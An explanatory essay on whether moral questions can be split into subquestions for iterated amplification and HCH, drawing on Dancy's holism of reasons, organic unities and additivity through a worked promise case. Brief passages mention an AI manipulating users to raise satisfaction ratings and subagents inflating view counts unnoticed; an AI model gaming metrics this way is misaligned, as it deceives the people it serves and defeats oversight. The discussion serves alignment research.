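# Can moral judgment be broken into subquestions for AI amplification?

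## How do amplification schemes answer a question by splitting it up?

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions that are too hard for any one person. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current AI, and uses their answers to work out an answer to the original question. The AI then learns to give that answer directly, which makes it a better helper with the next, harder question. Paul Christiano was writing about the idea by 2016 and later published the main paper on it while at OpenAI. A closely related idea, factored cognition, is to do a piece of thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks, and amplification can succeed only to the extent that thinking can be divided this way.

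Advocates of amplification want it to help with policy and planning, where facts and values mix. Many moral philosophers, however, hold that a sound verdict on what to do comes from weighing everything in context, and that a fact that counts one way in one situation may count differently in another. If they are right, good answers to all the parts of a moral question might still not combine into a sound verdict. These philosophers were not writing about AI, and they did not apply their view to amplification themselves.

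### The training loop

Engineers training a machine-learning system need some way to tell how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks for which neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of such a problem to judge an answer, and the real results may take years to arrive. Engineers can use something easy to measure instead, but the system may then learn to raise the measure in illegitimate ways. For example, a system that maximises reported user satisfaction might manipulate people into giving high ratings.

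Their proposal builds the training signal from easier problems. H is a human expert, X is the AI agent being trained, and Amplify^H(X) is H together with several copies of X that H can consult.

1. H receives a question Q.
2. H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of X answers it, so that A₁ = X(Q₁).
3. H reads A₁, asks Q₂, and carries on until all k subquestions have answers. The designers fix k in advance.
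4. H works out an answer A to the original question in the light of the subanswers. This step is recombination.
5. The system stores the exchange as a transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
6. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give A straight away on receiving Q. This step is distillation: training one model to give directly the answers that the human and the copies gave together.

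To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, on the transcripts to predict which subquestions H would ask and what final answer H would give. H′ then replaces H in producing the pairs on which X trains. H′ needs far fewer examples than X would because it only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies.

At the start X answers at random, so Amplify^H(X) amounts to H working alone, and X learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then hand simple questions to X and work on slightly harder ones, and X learns those answers too. At each stage the combination should be a little better than X alone, and X learns to match it. The scheme depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. The improvement can be small, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do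 ten percent better than one.

The method uses no answer key. H implicitly sets the standard for a good answer by choosing the subquestions and combining the replies, so the method looks suited to questions of value, where nobody has a key. The copies work independently of one another, whereas in debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. H may still ask the subquestions one after another and let earlier answers shape later questions.

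Once trained, X answers questions without the tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect that X may solve the task quite differently, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Even so, the philosophers' worry may still apply, because X learns to match answers produced by splitting, and a fault in the splitting would seem to reach X however it computes. The paper's experiments do not settle the matter, since they cover five algorithmic puzzles and use a hand-written program in place of H.

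### A transit system as a tree

Christiano and colleagues explain the splitting with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. An AI that learned to copy human opinions on transit might be far from optimal, because the opinions are. Data on how transit systems fare in the long run come with a ten-year delay. So H splits the question, and the parts split again. Here is a shortened form of their tree:

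- Which of the two designs is better?
  - How useful is each design?
    - Which routes and which groups of riders does each serve well or badly?
    - How many people can it carry, and how many are likely to use it?
    - How do delays, speeds and waiting times compare?
  - What does each design cost in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
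    - What will the project do to the landscape and to the life of the city?
    - How should the city trade costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

Each question in such a tree belongs to a node, one deliberator who sees that question and the answers to any subquestions they ask. The top node, called the root, receives the original question and gives the final answer.

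Some of the questions are factual, such as what a comparable project cost. Weighing present costs against later ones depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much the city cares about its future, which nobody can look up. Answering the root question takes more judgment of this kind, because it means weighing usefulness against cost and risk. Christiano and colleagues grant that combining the answers takes value judgments.

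When the question is arithmetic, the root has almost nothing to judge. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" It comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that studied how far reasoning can be divided. A person who cannot work out the answer in fifteen minutes can ask one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add their answers, 1,505,700 and 255,969, to get 1,761,669. The distributive law guarantees that adding the two products gives the right answer, and neither helper needs to know what the other is doing or why anyone wants the number. The transit tree has no such law, so the root has to decide what overall answer the subanswers support.

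The result also depends on what each node knows about the case. A question such as "What are the largest risks in this design?" may come with a hundred-page document that no single node has time to read. Christiano and colleagues let H look at small pieces of the document as needed, and hope that the subquestions will depend on smaller and smaller pieces, until each depends on an isolated fact. The alternative is passing context, which means sending a node the surrounding facts of the case along with its subquestion. This takes reading time, and a node that receives all the context has as much to read as the person the tree was meant to help.

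### HCH, or the tree without a limit

If distillation worked perfectly, each round would produce a model that answers exactly as a person would with the previous model's help. Let X₀ be the person answering alone, and let Xₙ₊₁ = Amplify^H(Xₙ). If each person above the bottom level asks two subquestions, X₁ answers as three people would, one who asks and two who reply. X₁₀ answers as a tree of 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 people would. At fifteen minutes each, that is about 512 hours of work, though the person at the root spends only fifteen minutes.

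*Humans consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2016) describes the limit of this process, called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers any question as that person would if they had the same machine. They can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. In the notation above, HCH = Amplify^H(HCH), so another round of amplification leaves HCH unchanged.

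Christiano offered HCH as the best precisely specified model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment". People who want an AI to act on their wishes usually mean what they would want after thinking the matter through, but that phrase is too vague to train a machine on. HCH replaces it with a definite process in which the person gets their own careful answer to every question that seems relevant before committing to a judgment. Every step is the same person's reasoning, so the process adds no outside standard.

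The equation comes from Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, in which a person has a few days to answer each question and can put subquestions to an oracle. If J is the oracle and R[J] is what the person answers with its help, then J gives the person's considered judgment when J = R[J]. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, a term also used in moral philosophy, because further reflection doesn't change the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer partly at random, but it doesn't guarantee that J's answers are good. Christiano imagines an answer so infectious that whoever reads it gives the same answer to their own question, which would also satisfy the equation. He also concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the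 child's snap reaction. He is hopeful about adults because they know to ask things like how best to approach a question, but he still called HCH "a pretty problematic model".

HCH has two versions, which differ in what can pass between nodes. In weak HCH, nodes can only pass questions down the tree and answers back up. In strong HCH, they can also message each other directly and read and write to a shared memory. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, notes that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. Zhu cares about the difference because it affects how knowledge can grow. A tree of people who know no calculus would struggle to design a rocket if each of them started afresh, but they might manage it if they could build up shared notes.

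In Ought's taxonomy, a node that consults a helper gets back an answer and a pointer to that helper, which it can use to ask a follow-up question or pass to another node. The difference between weak and strong HCH may matter more for moral questions than for rockets. In weak HCH, a node that discovers something that changes the meaning of its neighbour's question can't tell the neighbour. It can only include the discovery in its own answer and rely on the node above to notice. In strong HCH, it could write the discovery where the neighbour would see it. This is an inference from the definitions, and neither Zhu nor Ought draws it for moral cases.

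### The factored cognition hypothesis and the case for splitting

Nobody can build the endless tree of people that HCH requires, so Ought (2018) set out to learn how much a real tree could do. In the set-up it described in a talk that year, each participant gets a workspace containing one question and can write notes, send subquestions to other participants, or reply. Each has a short time, such as fifteen minutes, and sees nothing of the other workspaces except the questions and answers that pass between them. This isolation is meant to stop anyone from building up an understanding of the problem that isn't written down, so that a machine could in principle learn the whole procedure from the record. Ought's introductory page for the project, *Factored Cognition*, describes the participants as people "who don't know the big picture".

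The factored cognition hypothesis is that, for essentially every important task, some tree of short and mostly independent contributions can match one person who works on the task for a long time. A bolder version is that a large enough tree could match or beat any other systematic way of solving problems. Ought raised both as open questions, and expected trouble with problems that people usually solve by learning concepts over weeks, or by adjusting a picture of the evidence that they cannot easily put into words. Zhu reports that Christiano made a similar concession about translation between languages, where a node may at some point have to rely on a correlation without breaking it down further.

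Advocates accept these difficulties because they want to see how an AI reaches its answers. When engineers train a system only on its results, they do not observe what it is trying to do. If the system instead imitates small reasoning steps that people have approved, a bad outcome can arise only through a sequence of approved steps. Ought thought this a much better starting point, though far from a guarantee. Ought's primer from some years later, also titled *Factored Cognition*, distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning, from outcome-based ones, in which they supervise the final result. Distillation makes the reasoning harder to see, because a distilled model reproduces the tree's answers without its steps, so Ought also wanted ways of looking inside the model.

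Advocates acknowledge a weak point in the safety argument. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another group, which does not know what the views are for, delivers them by counting every view three times. Ought describes the general problem in its taxonomy. No node makes what looks like a mistake from its own position, and the failure goes unnoticed because no node sees the whole tree. Ought suggests a command that gives a node a record of the entire tree. But the record of a large tree is too big for one node to read, so the nodes would have to examine it in pieces, and Ought admits that this may fail for the same reason that the original problem was hard.

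In 2025 and 2026, splitting up questions has spread more widely than the training scheme built around it. Developers of AI agents now commonly let one language model divide a job among subagents, which work separately and report back. This is the same structure as weak HCH. Developers usually do this to save time or to handle a job too long for one model to handle at once, and a team that writes software this way can test whether the parts fit together. Christiano and colleagues put a person at the root because they wanted to answer questions that have no such test. Using split-up reasoning to help people supervise AI is closer to their purpose. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, describes recording how people solve problems through explicit steps in narrow contexts, training models to imitate them, and using these models as trusted assistants in evaluation and oversight.

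### Maya's promise

Advocates of splitting include questions of value among their examples. Ought's taxonomy lists advice on how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good as a sample task, and CeSIA uses the same task as its worked example. That task involves a sum of money and something to maximise, but many moral questions have neither. An invented case of this more ordinary kind will serve as a test.

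Maya's father is dying. Her brother is in prison, and she promised him she wouldn't tell their father. He got her to promise by falsely saying that the doctors had advised keeping it secret. Now her father asks her directly where his son is. Should she tell him?

Suppose that the question goes to the root of a tree, and that the root knows all of this. With fifteen minutes to spend, it might send out five subquestions and get these replies:

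- Q: Should Maya tell her father that his son is in prison?
  - Q₁: Did Maya promise to keep it from him, and does that count? A₁: Yes. She gave her brother her word, and that is a serious reason for silence.
  - Q₂: Would a false or evasive reply deceive her father? A₂: Yes. He has asked her directly and will rely on what she says.
  - Q₃: Would the truth harm him? A₃: It would grieve him, but there is no medical reason to keep it from him.
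  - Q₄: Does he have a claim to know? A₄: Yes. It concerns his own son, and he has little time left in which to write to him or forgive him.
  - Q₅: What would telling cost her brother? A₅: Shame, and probably some of his trust in his sister.

This is the obvious tree, and every reply in it is sensible given the information its node received. The node that dealt with the promise lacked the information about how the brother obtained it, because the root did not pass that on. The transcript is now (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q₅, A₅), and only the last entry, the answer to Q, is missing. In the multiplication example, the root finished at this point by adding up the parts. The remaining question is whether Maya's five answers can be combined into a verdict in the same way.

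## Does a consideration count the same way in every situation?

A promise that rests on fraud, as Maya's does, may give no reason to keep it. In that case, the reply A₁ in her tree is false, because it describes her promise as a serious reason for silence. The root answer will then be based partly on a reason that does not exist.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy built a general theory around cases of this kind in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He uses "reason" to mean something that counts for or against an act but doesn't by itself settle what to do. His holism of reasons is the view that a fact which is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason on the other side. Atomism, his name for the opposing view, is that a reason counts on the same side wherever it occurs.

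### Reasons that change direction

Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, starts with a reason for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I also believe that I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red look is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy insists that it is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, not even a weak one that other evidence outweighs.

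Reasons for action seem to behave the same way. An act's illegality normally counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library, an example discussed in *Moral Generalism* (Väyrynen, 2006). Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but Dancy denies that this is any reason to do it.

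Promises are a harder test, because a long tradition holds that they always count the same way. W. D. Ross, whose 1930 book listed prima facie duties (duties that bind unless a weightier one conflicts with them), held that having promised to do something is always some reason to do it. Dancy asks whether this still holds if I have promised not to keep my next three promises.

If other considerations outweigh Maya's promise, A₁ is still true, and the root can weigh them against the promise when it combines the replies. But if the lie cancels the promise, the error is already in the node's answer to Q₁.

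### Enabling, disabling, strengthening and weakening

Dancy explains these changes by distinguishing reasons from other facts that bear on what to do. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, works through Dancy's main example, which runs roughly like this:

1. I promised to do this.
2. Nobody forced the promise out of me.
3. I am able to do it.
4. I have no stronger reason against doing it.
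5. So I ought to do it.

Only line 1 is a reason to act, which Dancy calls a favourer. The fact that I can do something is no reason to do it, and neither is the fact that nobody forced me to promise it. Lines 2 and 3 are enablers, meaning that line 1 would give me no reason if either were false. A fact that cancels a reason, such as a threat that forced the promise, is a disabler. Line 4 differs because a promise remains some reason to act even when a stronger reason outweighs it. Väyrynen's version of the example adds further conditions: no fraud or manipulation lay behind the promise, the promiser was not insane, and the promised act is not itself immoral.

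Other facts change how strong a reason is. If a woman is in trouble, I have a reason to help her. If I am the only other person around, that reason is stronger, though my being the only one there is no reason by itself. Dancy calls this fact an intensifier. If the trouble is all her own fault, the reason is weaker, and he calls that fact an attenuator.

Maya's case contains examples of each. Her promise is the favourer, and her brother's lie about the doctors disables it. Her father has little time left, which strengthens his claim to know but would be no reason to tell him if he had no such claim. The lie also seems to weaken one of the downsides in A₅, the loss of her brother's trust, since he has less right to complain after deceiving her. And if Maya can keep the promise only by lying to a dying man who has asked her directly, the promise may fail Väyrynen's condition that the promised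 act is not immoral. So the node answering Q₁ needs two facts from elsewhere in the story, how the brother got the promise and what the father has asked, and the node answering Q₅ needs the first as well.

None of this shows that Maya should tell. Chwang, who argues that promises made under coercion have no moral force, adds that a person may still have to keep such a promise for some other reason. Even if Maya's promise gives her no duty to her brother, she could still have reason to spare him shame.

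Vorobej also corrects a detail in Dancy's account, which helps show how A₁ went wrong. Dancy writes as if a promise would give no reason in the absence of an enabler. But leaving line 3 off the list does not undermine line 1; only the falsity of line 3 does. Likewise, fraud undermines a promise, but failing to mention whether there was fraud does not. A node that isn't told how a promise came about will reasonably assume that it came about in the ordinary way. The question gives no sign that a fact is missing, and the node's reply reads exactly as it would if the promise were sound.

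### From holism to particularism

Dancy uses holism to argue for particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general moral principles. Under a principle of Ross's kind, a feature such as breaking a promise counts the same way in every case. If a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, it is a mistake to infer that a feature must matter in this case because it mattered in the last one. Dancy still thinks experience is useful, because it teaches people what to look out for.

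Dancy also attacks a test that his opponents, the generalists, might use to find their principles. Under this test, a feature matters in a given case if it would decide the issue were it the only relevant feature. Dancy answers that every feature passes, since the only relevant feature will always decide the issue. Dropping the word "relevant" does not help, because no act has kindness as its only feature. He compares the test to working out what one footballer contributed to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

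Sending Q₁ to a node without the rest of the story comes close to running this test, but a person asked whether a promise counts will imagine one with the usual features. Dancy himself allows that some reasons have a default status, as Ridge and McKeever report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). For example, when pain is bad, nothing further has to explain why, but when it is not bad, something must. The isolated node therefore gives the default answer, which will often be right, but people are most likely to want a tree's help with unusual cases.

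### Replies on behalf of principles

Some generalists, including Joseph Raz and Brad Hooker, deny that Maya's promise was ever the complete reason. They think a complete reason includes its conditions, as in "I made a free and informed promise to do something permissible", and that a reason stated in full does not change direction. Dancy replies that being free is no part of what counts in favour of keeping a promise, and that adding conditions only guarantees that the list contains a reason. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, observes that examples can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the reason is in each example. The dispute hardly matters for a tree, because the node answering Q₁ needs information about the fraud whether the absence of fraud is part of the reason or a condition on it.

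Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that particularism does not follow from holism, because a principle can list its own exceptions. For example, having promised to do something might always be a reason to do it, provided that the promise was informed and free, the act is permissible, the other person has not released the promiser, and any other listed conditions are met. Under this principle, a promise can count in one case and not in another, as holism requires, but the principle itself holds in every case. They interpret Kant similarly, as thinking that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle.

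Dancy answers that if reasons behave as holists think, principles could capture them only by a "cosmic accident." McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, a principle that excludes the sadist's pleasure is no accident.

Generalists also argue that the list of exceptions must be finite. Particularists agree that people sometimes know what is right. But to know that a reason holds in a particular case, a person must be sensitive to whatever might cancel it, and a limited human mind could not manage this if the possible cancelling facts were endless. Critics answer that people gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles, or that a wise person's skill may fail in a completely new situation. The second answer seems right about people, but it is less reassuring about a method meant to handle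 questions beyond anyone's experience.

In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen defends principles that don't need a complete list of exceptions. He starts from the idea that if something is a reason, one can ask why it is, and he calls the answer the reason's normative basis. If the reason not to lie is that lies undermine a useful practice of trusting people's word, then a lie told in the board game Diplomacy, where everyone expects lies, may not be wrong, as long as the damage stays inside the game. If lying is wrong because the other person is entitled to the truth, there may be no reason against lying to a death squad that is looking for one's daughter. Under a hedged principle, lying is always a reason against an act provided that this basis, whatever it is, is present. Moral theory is left to identify the basis, which explains both the rule and its exceptions.

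Other philosophers accept that many reasons change direction, counting for an act in one situation and against it in another, but hold that some do not. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a creature without reason always counts against an act. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, sets out a weak particularism on which only some considerations change direction, and he argues that its defenders cannot appeal to holism about all reasons. Among particularists, Dancy thinks that a cruel response may occasionally be exactly what a situation calls for, while others accept that cruelty always counts against an act. A more careful form of holism allows for reasons that never change direction, since it denies only that a reason must keep its direction simply because it is a reason.

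If there are such invariant reasons, a node can determine whether they count for or against an act without the rest of the case, but it may still be unable to tell whether they are present. Väyrynen suggests that cruelty might be the infliction of pain or distress on unwilling victims purely for one's own enjoyment. To apply that description, the node has to know whether the victim was willing and why the agent acted, which are facts about the context. It would also need the context to judge how strong the reason is.

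### A weight that depends on the story

Dancy criticizes people for picturing reasons as goods on a kitchen scale, where a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, keeps the scale but lets context set the weights. Each consideration has a default weight apart from any particular case and an embedded weight within a given case. Context determines the embedded weights before they are compared.

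Some invented numbers show how this affects a tree. Suppose the only considerations are the promise and the father's claim to know. A promise like Maya's has a default weight of 6 for silence, and a parent's claim to know about a child has a default weight of 5 for telling. Nodes without the story will return these defaults, so silence wins. In the actual case, the lie reduces the promise's weight to 0 and the father's short time raises the weight of his claim to, say, 7, so telling should win. The tree gives the wrong verdict even though both nodes reasoned well about promises and parents in general.

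If holism is true, a node that has only the question "How much does the promise matter?" cannot reliably answer it, because the weight of the promise depends on other facts in the case. A node that also has the story can. The same person does not have to judge every consideration, so five people who all know Maya's story could take one each. Holism is therefore a reason against splitting the judgment without context, but it does not rule out splitting it among people who have the context. Neither Dancy nor Tucker discusses divided deliberation, so this conclusion is an inference from their accounts of reasons. It also does not settle whether the weights, once fixed, simply add up.

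A node without the story can also give a conditional answer, such as that the promise counts unless the brother got it by fraud or threats, has released her, and so on. The root, which has the story, can then apply the conditions. The dispute about principles affects how well this works. If McKeever and Ridge are right that the exceptions are finite, and the list is short enough to write in a reply, a conditional answer can replace the story. If the list has no end, the node can give only some of the exceptions.

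Giving a node only part of the story can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose that Maya found out about the lie a week ago, then called her brother and promised again to keep the secret. A node that is told about the fraud but not the phone call will wrongly report that her word doesn't bind her. Väyrynen notes that facts which cancel a reason can themselves be cancelled. For example, someone who is planning to invade a country promises, under threat of force, not to do it. A promise made under threat normally doesn't bind, but this one may, because the threat was justified.

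### How much of the case must travel?

If the root sends only some of the facts, it has to pick out the ones that matter to a question it has not yet answered. Particularists give little help, since they think almost anything can matter in the right setting. McKeever and Ridge's *Turning on Default Reasons* discusses this point using the example of a shoelace's colour. Väyrynen notes that the colour could matter if wearing red laces were a signal to an accomplice in a crime.

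His idea of a normative basis offers a more orderly way to choose which facts to send. The root could ask why promises bind, then send the facts that show whether the explanation holds in Maya's case. But which facts those are depends on the explanation. If promises bind because they sustain a useful practice of trust, the node needs facts about who would learn that Maya broke hers. If they bind because the other person has a right to rely on them, it needs facts about how her brother got the promise. Whoever picks the facts has therefore taken a position in moral theory, perhaps without noticing, before the node starts on its question.

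The safe course is to send each person in the tree the whole case. Maya's story takes less than a minute to read, so for her case this adds almost no work. But Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred-page file, which would take 200 minutes to read at two minutes a page, and each person has only fifteen minutes. In the tree of 2,047 people, reading alone would take more than 6,800 hours, about thirteen times the 512 hours meant for the whole tree.

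Christiano and colleagues would rather let a person look up small pieces of the file as needed. That works well for fraud, which anyone who has thought about promises knows to check for. It works less well for an unusual fact like the phone call, because whoever is answering a subquestion has to suspect that such a fact exists before looking it up. Models can read much faster than people, so each copy of X that answers a subquestion might read the whole file, but H would still be a person with limited time.

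If every node needs the whole case, the tree doesn't reduce how much each person has to read, but it can still reduce how much each has to think about. One person can spend fifteen minutes on only the promise while another considers the father, and anyone who wants to check the reasoning can see in the transcript where each judgment came from.

Maya's case is short enough for every node to read in full. When they do, two of the five replies change and the other three stay the same. A₁ becomes "The promise gives her no reason for silence, because her brother got it by deceiving her." A₅ becomes "He will feel shame and may trust her less, but the loss of his trust counts for less because he deceived her first." All five replies are now sound for this case, but the root still has to derive a verdict from them.

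## Can a verdict be reached by adding up separate answers?

The simplest thing Maya's root could do with five sound replies is to add them up, as a root does with the two products in the multiplication example. Each node would score its own consideration, above zero if it favours telling and below zero if it favours silence, and Maya should tell her father if the total is positive. Such a verdict is additive, meaning that it equals the sum of separate scores, one for each consideration:

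V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here V is the verdict and w₁ to wₙ are the scores of the n considerations. An additive verdict would suit a tree well because adding takes no moral judgment. All the judgment would be in the nodes' replies, where a person could check it piece by piece. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether values and reasons add up in this way.

### Wholes and their parts

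Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, warned against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness does not always have much value either, since people are aware of plenty of dull things, but that awareness of something beautiful has great value. He called wholes "organic" when their value differs from the sum of their parts' values, and philosophers now call them organic unities.

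Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of a painting that is good because its two halves contrast well. If one critic marked only the left half and another only the right, the sum of their marks would leave out the value of the contrast. Many philosophers accept Moore's principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, although *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it.

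Moore's claim is about value, meaning how good or bad something is. Dancy's holism is about reasons, and a person could accept either view without the other. But Dancy also has a view about value, and here he disagrees with Moore. Moore held that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it, and that any extra value belongs only to the whole, just as two stones are two in number though neither stone is two. Dancy thinks a part's own value can change with its surroundings.

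Punishment shows how Moore's and Dancy's views differ. According to *Retribution and organic unities* (2006), which defends Dancy's side, Moore thought a crime and its punishment are both bad in themselves, but the two together are less bad than the crime unpunished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crime scores −10, the pain of punishment −4, and the two together −8. On Moore's view, the parts keep their scores and the combination adds +6. On Dancy's view, the pain's score may change when the person deserves it. If the crime still scores −10, the pain now scores +2.

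Both calculations reach −8, but they would divide the work differently in a tree. On Moore's view, two nodes can report −10 and −4 without knowing about each other's part, and someone who sees both has to supply the +6. On Dancy's view, the node scoring the punishment has to know about the crime, and the root only has to add. Sending every node all of Maya's story, as in the last section, fits Dancy's view. This is an inference from their views, since neither philosopher was discussing divided work.

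### Two cases that differ in one respect

One natural way to score a node is to imagine two cases that differ only in the consideration it covers, and to ask how different the verdicts should be. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to compare killing with letting die. In one case, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones comes to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no weight of its own.

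Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) objects to the last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thought this step assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This in turn assumes that the moral status of an act is the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. But someone might produce another pair, matched just as carefully, in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If one pair were enough to settle the general question, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not.

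The same thing happens with Maya's promise. A Maya who freely promised to keep the secret is in a really different moral position from one who promised nothing. But if her brother lied to her about the doctors, and the lie cancels the promise, then whether she promised makes no difference. A node that relied on the first comparison would give the root a score that is correct for that comparison but wrong for the Maya in the story.

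Kagan also asked why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. The time her father has left seems to multiply. If his claim to know scores 5, having little time might multiply it by 1.4, to 7. If he had no claim, the score would be zero however little time he had. So the subquestion of how much having little time counts for by itself has no correct numerical answer.

It is also hard to construct two cases that differ in only one way. Scott Hill argues that Rachels' cases differ in more than one, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could only kill or not kill. Hill adds a third case, in which the man finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and thinks this killing is worse than what either Smith or Jones did.

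Warren Quinn objects that Rachels asked the wrong question about the pair. In his view, killing is harder to justify than letting die, but an unjustified letting die may be just as bad as an unjustified killing. He compares this to the right to keep people out of one's home. That right gives way more easily to the police than to other citizens, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. So a node could correctly answer how bad it would be for Maya to break a promise without good reason, and the root could still wrongly treat that answer as a measure of how good her reason has to be.

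### When can scores add up?

Mathematicians and economists have worked out the conditions a ranking must meet for an additive score to represent it. Suppose the verdict depends on several factors, each of which can take different levels. The ranking is independent if, whichever factors are held fixed, the levels at which they are fixed never change how combinations of the others are ranked.

It is easy to see why an additive score needs this. Take two cases that share the same level of the third factor:

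w₁(a) + w₂(b) + w₃(c) compared with w₁(a′) + w₂(b′) + w₃(c)

The term w₃(c) appears on both sides and cancels, so the third factor cannot affect which case ranks higher. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, conversely, independence guarantees that an additive score exists if at least three factors each make a difference, the factors vary continuously, and the ranking has no sudden jumps. For yes-or-no facts, like whether Maya promised, independence is still necessary but not always sufficient.

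The condition about jumps excludes some familiar moral views. *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (Kagan, 1992) describes absolutists, who hold that no good result could justify killing an innocent person, and moderates, who think that enough good would. A moderate can give killing a score of −1,000 and each life saved a score of 10, so that saving 101 lives outweighs one killing. An absolutist cannot give killing any such score, because saving enough lives would outweigh it.

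Maya's promise fails the independence test. If her brother told the truth, her promise strengthens the case for silence, but if he lied, it makes no difference. An additive score that ranks the promise higher in the first case must also rank it higher in the second. Changing the numbers cannot help, because the test uses only the ranking. Holism in general denies independence, since it allows one fact to determine whether another is a reason at all.

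Changes in a reason's strength can also break independence. Tucker imagines an act that will benefit Bert, Ernie or both. Each benefit alone gives a reason of weight 10, but the two together weigh 18, because a second benefit adds less than the first. This might only reflect the choice of units, since scores of 9 each would put the cases in the same order. But suppose that benefiting Bert also has a drawback of weight 9. If Ernie gets nothing, benefiting Bert is better than doing nothing, because 10 − 9 = 1. If Ernie is getting his benefit anyway, benefiting Bert too is worse than benefiting Ernie alone, because 18 − 9 = 9, which is less than 10. Whether to benefit Bert now depends on whether Ernie benefits, so no fixed scores for the three factors will reproduce the ranking.

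### Repairing the sum with more questions

A root can still get the right total if it also asks how the facts interact. This time, points for silence are positive. One node, knowing only that Maya promised, scores the promise at 5. Another, knowing only that her brother lied about the doctors, scores the lie at 0. The root adds them and gets 5, but a promise won by that lie should score 0. The interaction is the score for the two facts together minus the sum of their separate scores, which here is 0 − 5 = −5. If a third node considers the promise and the lie together and replies with this interaction, the root gets 5 + 0 − 5 = 0.

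We can now add the phone call in which Maya promised again, knowing about the lie. We can suppose that a promise made twice counts only once, and that the second promise binds her because nobody deceived her into it.

| Facts in the case | Right score for silence | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| First promise | 5 | none |
| Lie | 0 | none |
| Second promise | 5 | none |
| First promise and lie | 0 | −5 |
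| Both promises | 5 | −5 |
| Lie and second promise | 5 | 0 |
| All three | 5 | +5 |

The single scores add up to 10 and the interactions between pairs to −10, so a root that considered only single facts and pairs would get 0 and conclude that Maya had no promise to keep. That total subtracts the first promise's 5 points twice, once because of the lie and once because the second promise duplicates the first. The final +5 corrects the double subtraction, but only a node that considers all three facts together can supply it.

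Any verdict on a finite list of considerations can be written in this way, by starting with single considerations, moving up to pairs, triples and larger groups, and recording at each stage what the smaller groups missed. So a verdict can be divided even when considerations interact, but the work grows with the number of interactions. Ten considerations form 45 pairs, so if only single considerations and pairs make a difference, the root needs 55 answers. If groups of every size do, it needs 1,023, which at fifteen minutes each would take about 256 hours, half the work of the tree of 2,047 people. Twenty considerations form more than a million groups.

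Adding more nodes does not solve the problem caused by the largest group. To find the interaction among all ten considerations, a node needs the verdict on all ten together, from which it subtracts the contributions of all the smaller groups. But that verdict is what the root was asked for. Splitting helps only if the large groups contribute nothing, or if somebody can tell what they contribute without judging the whole case.

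Ethical theory might supply this information in advance. Kagan treats working out how factors interact as a separate task from listing them. He thinks a complete theory of why the factors matter would explain which outweigh which, but that philosophers almost never work out their theories in such detail.

Grouping related considerations reduces the number of questions. If ten considerations fall into two sets of five, and nothing in one set affects the other, there are only 31 groups in each set, or 62 in total. The considerations in Maya's case fall naturally into two sets, one about her brother and the promise and the other about her father. But these sets aren't independent, because what her father asked may affect whether the promise binds her.

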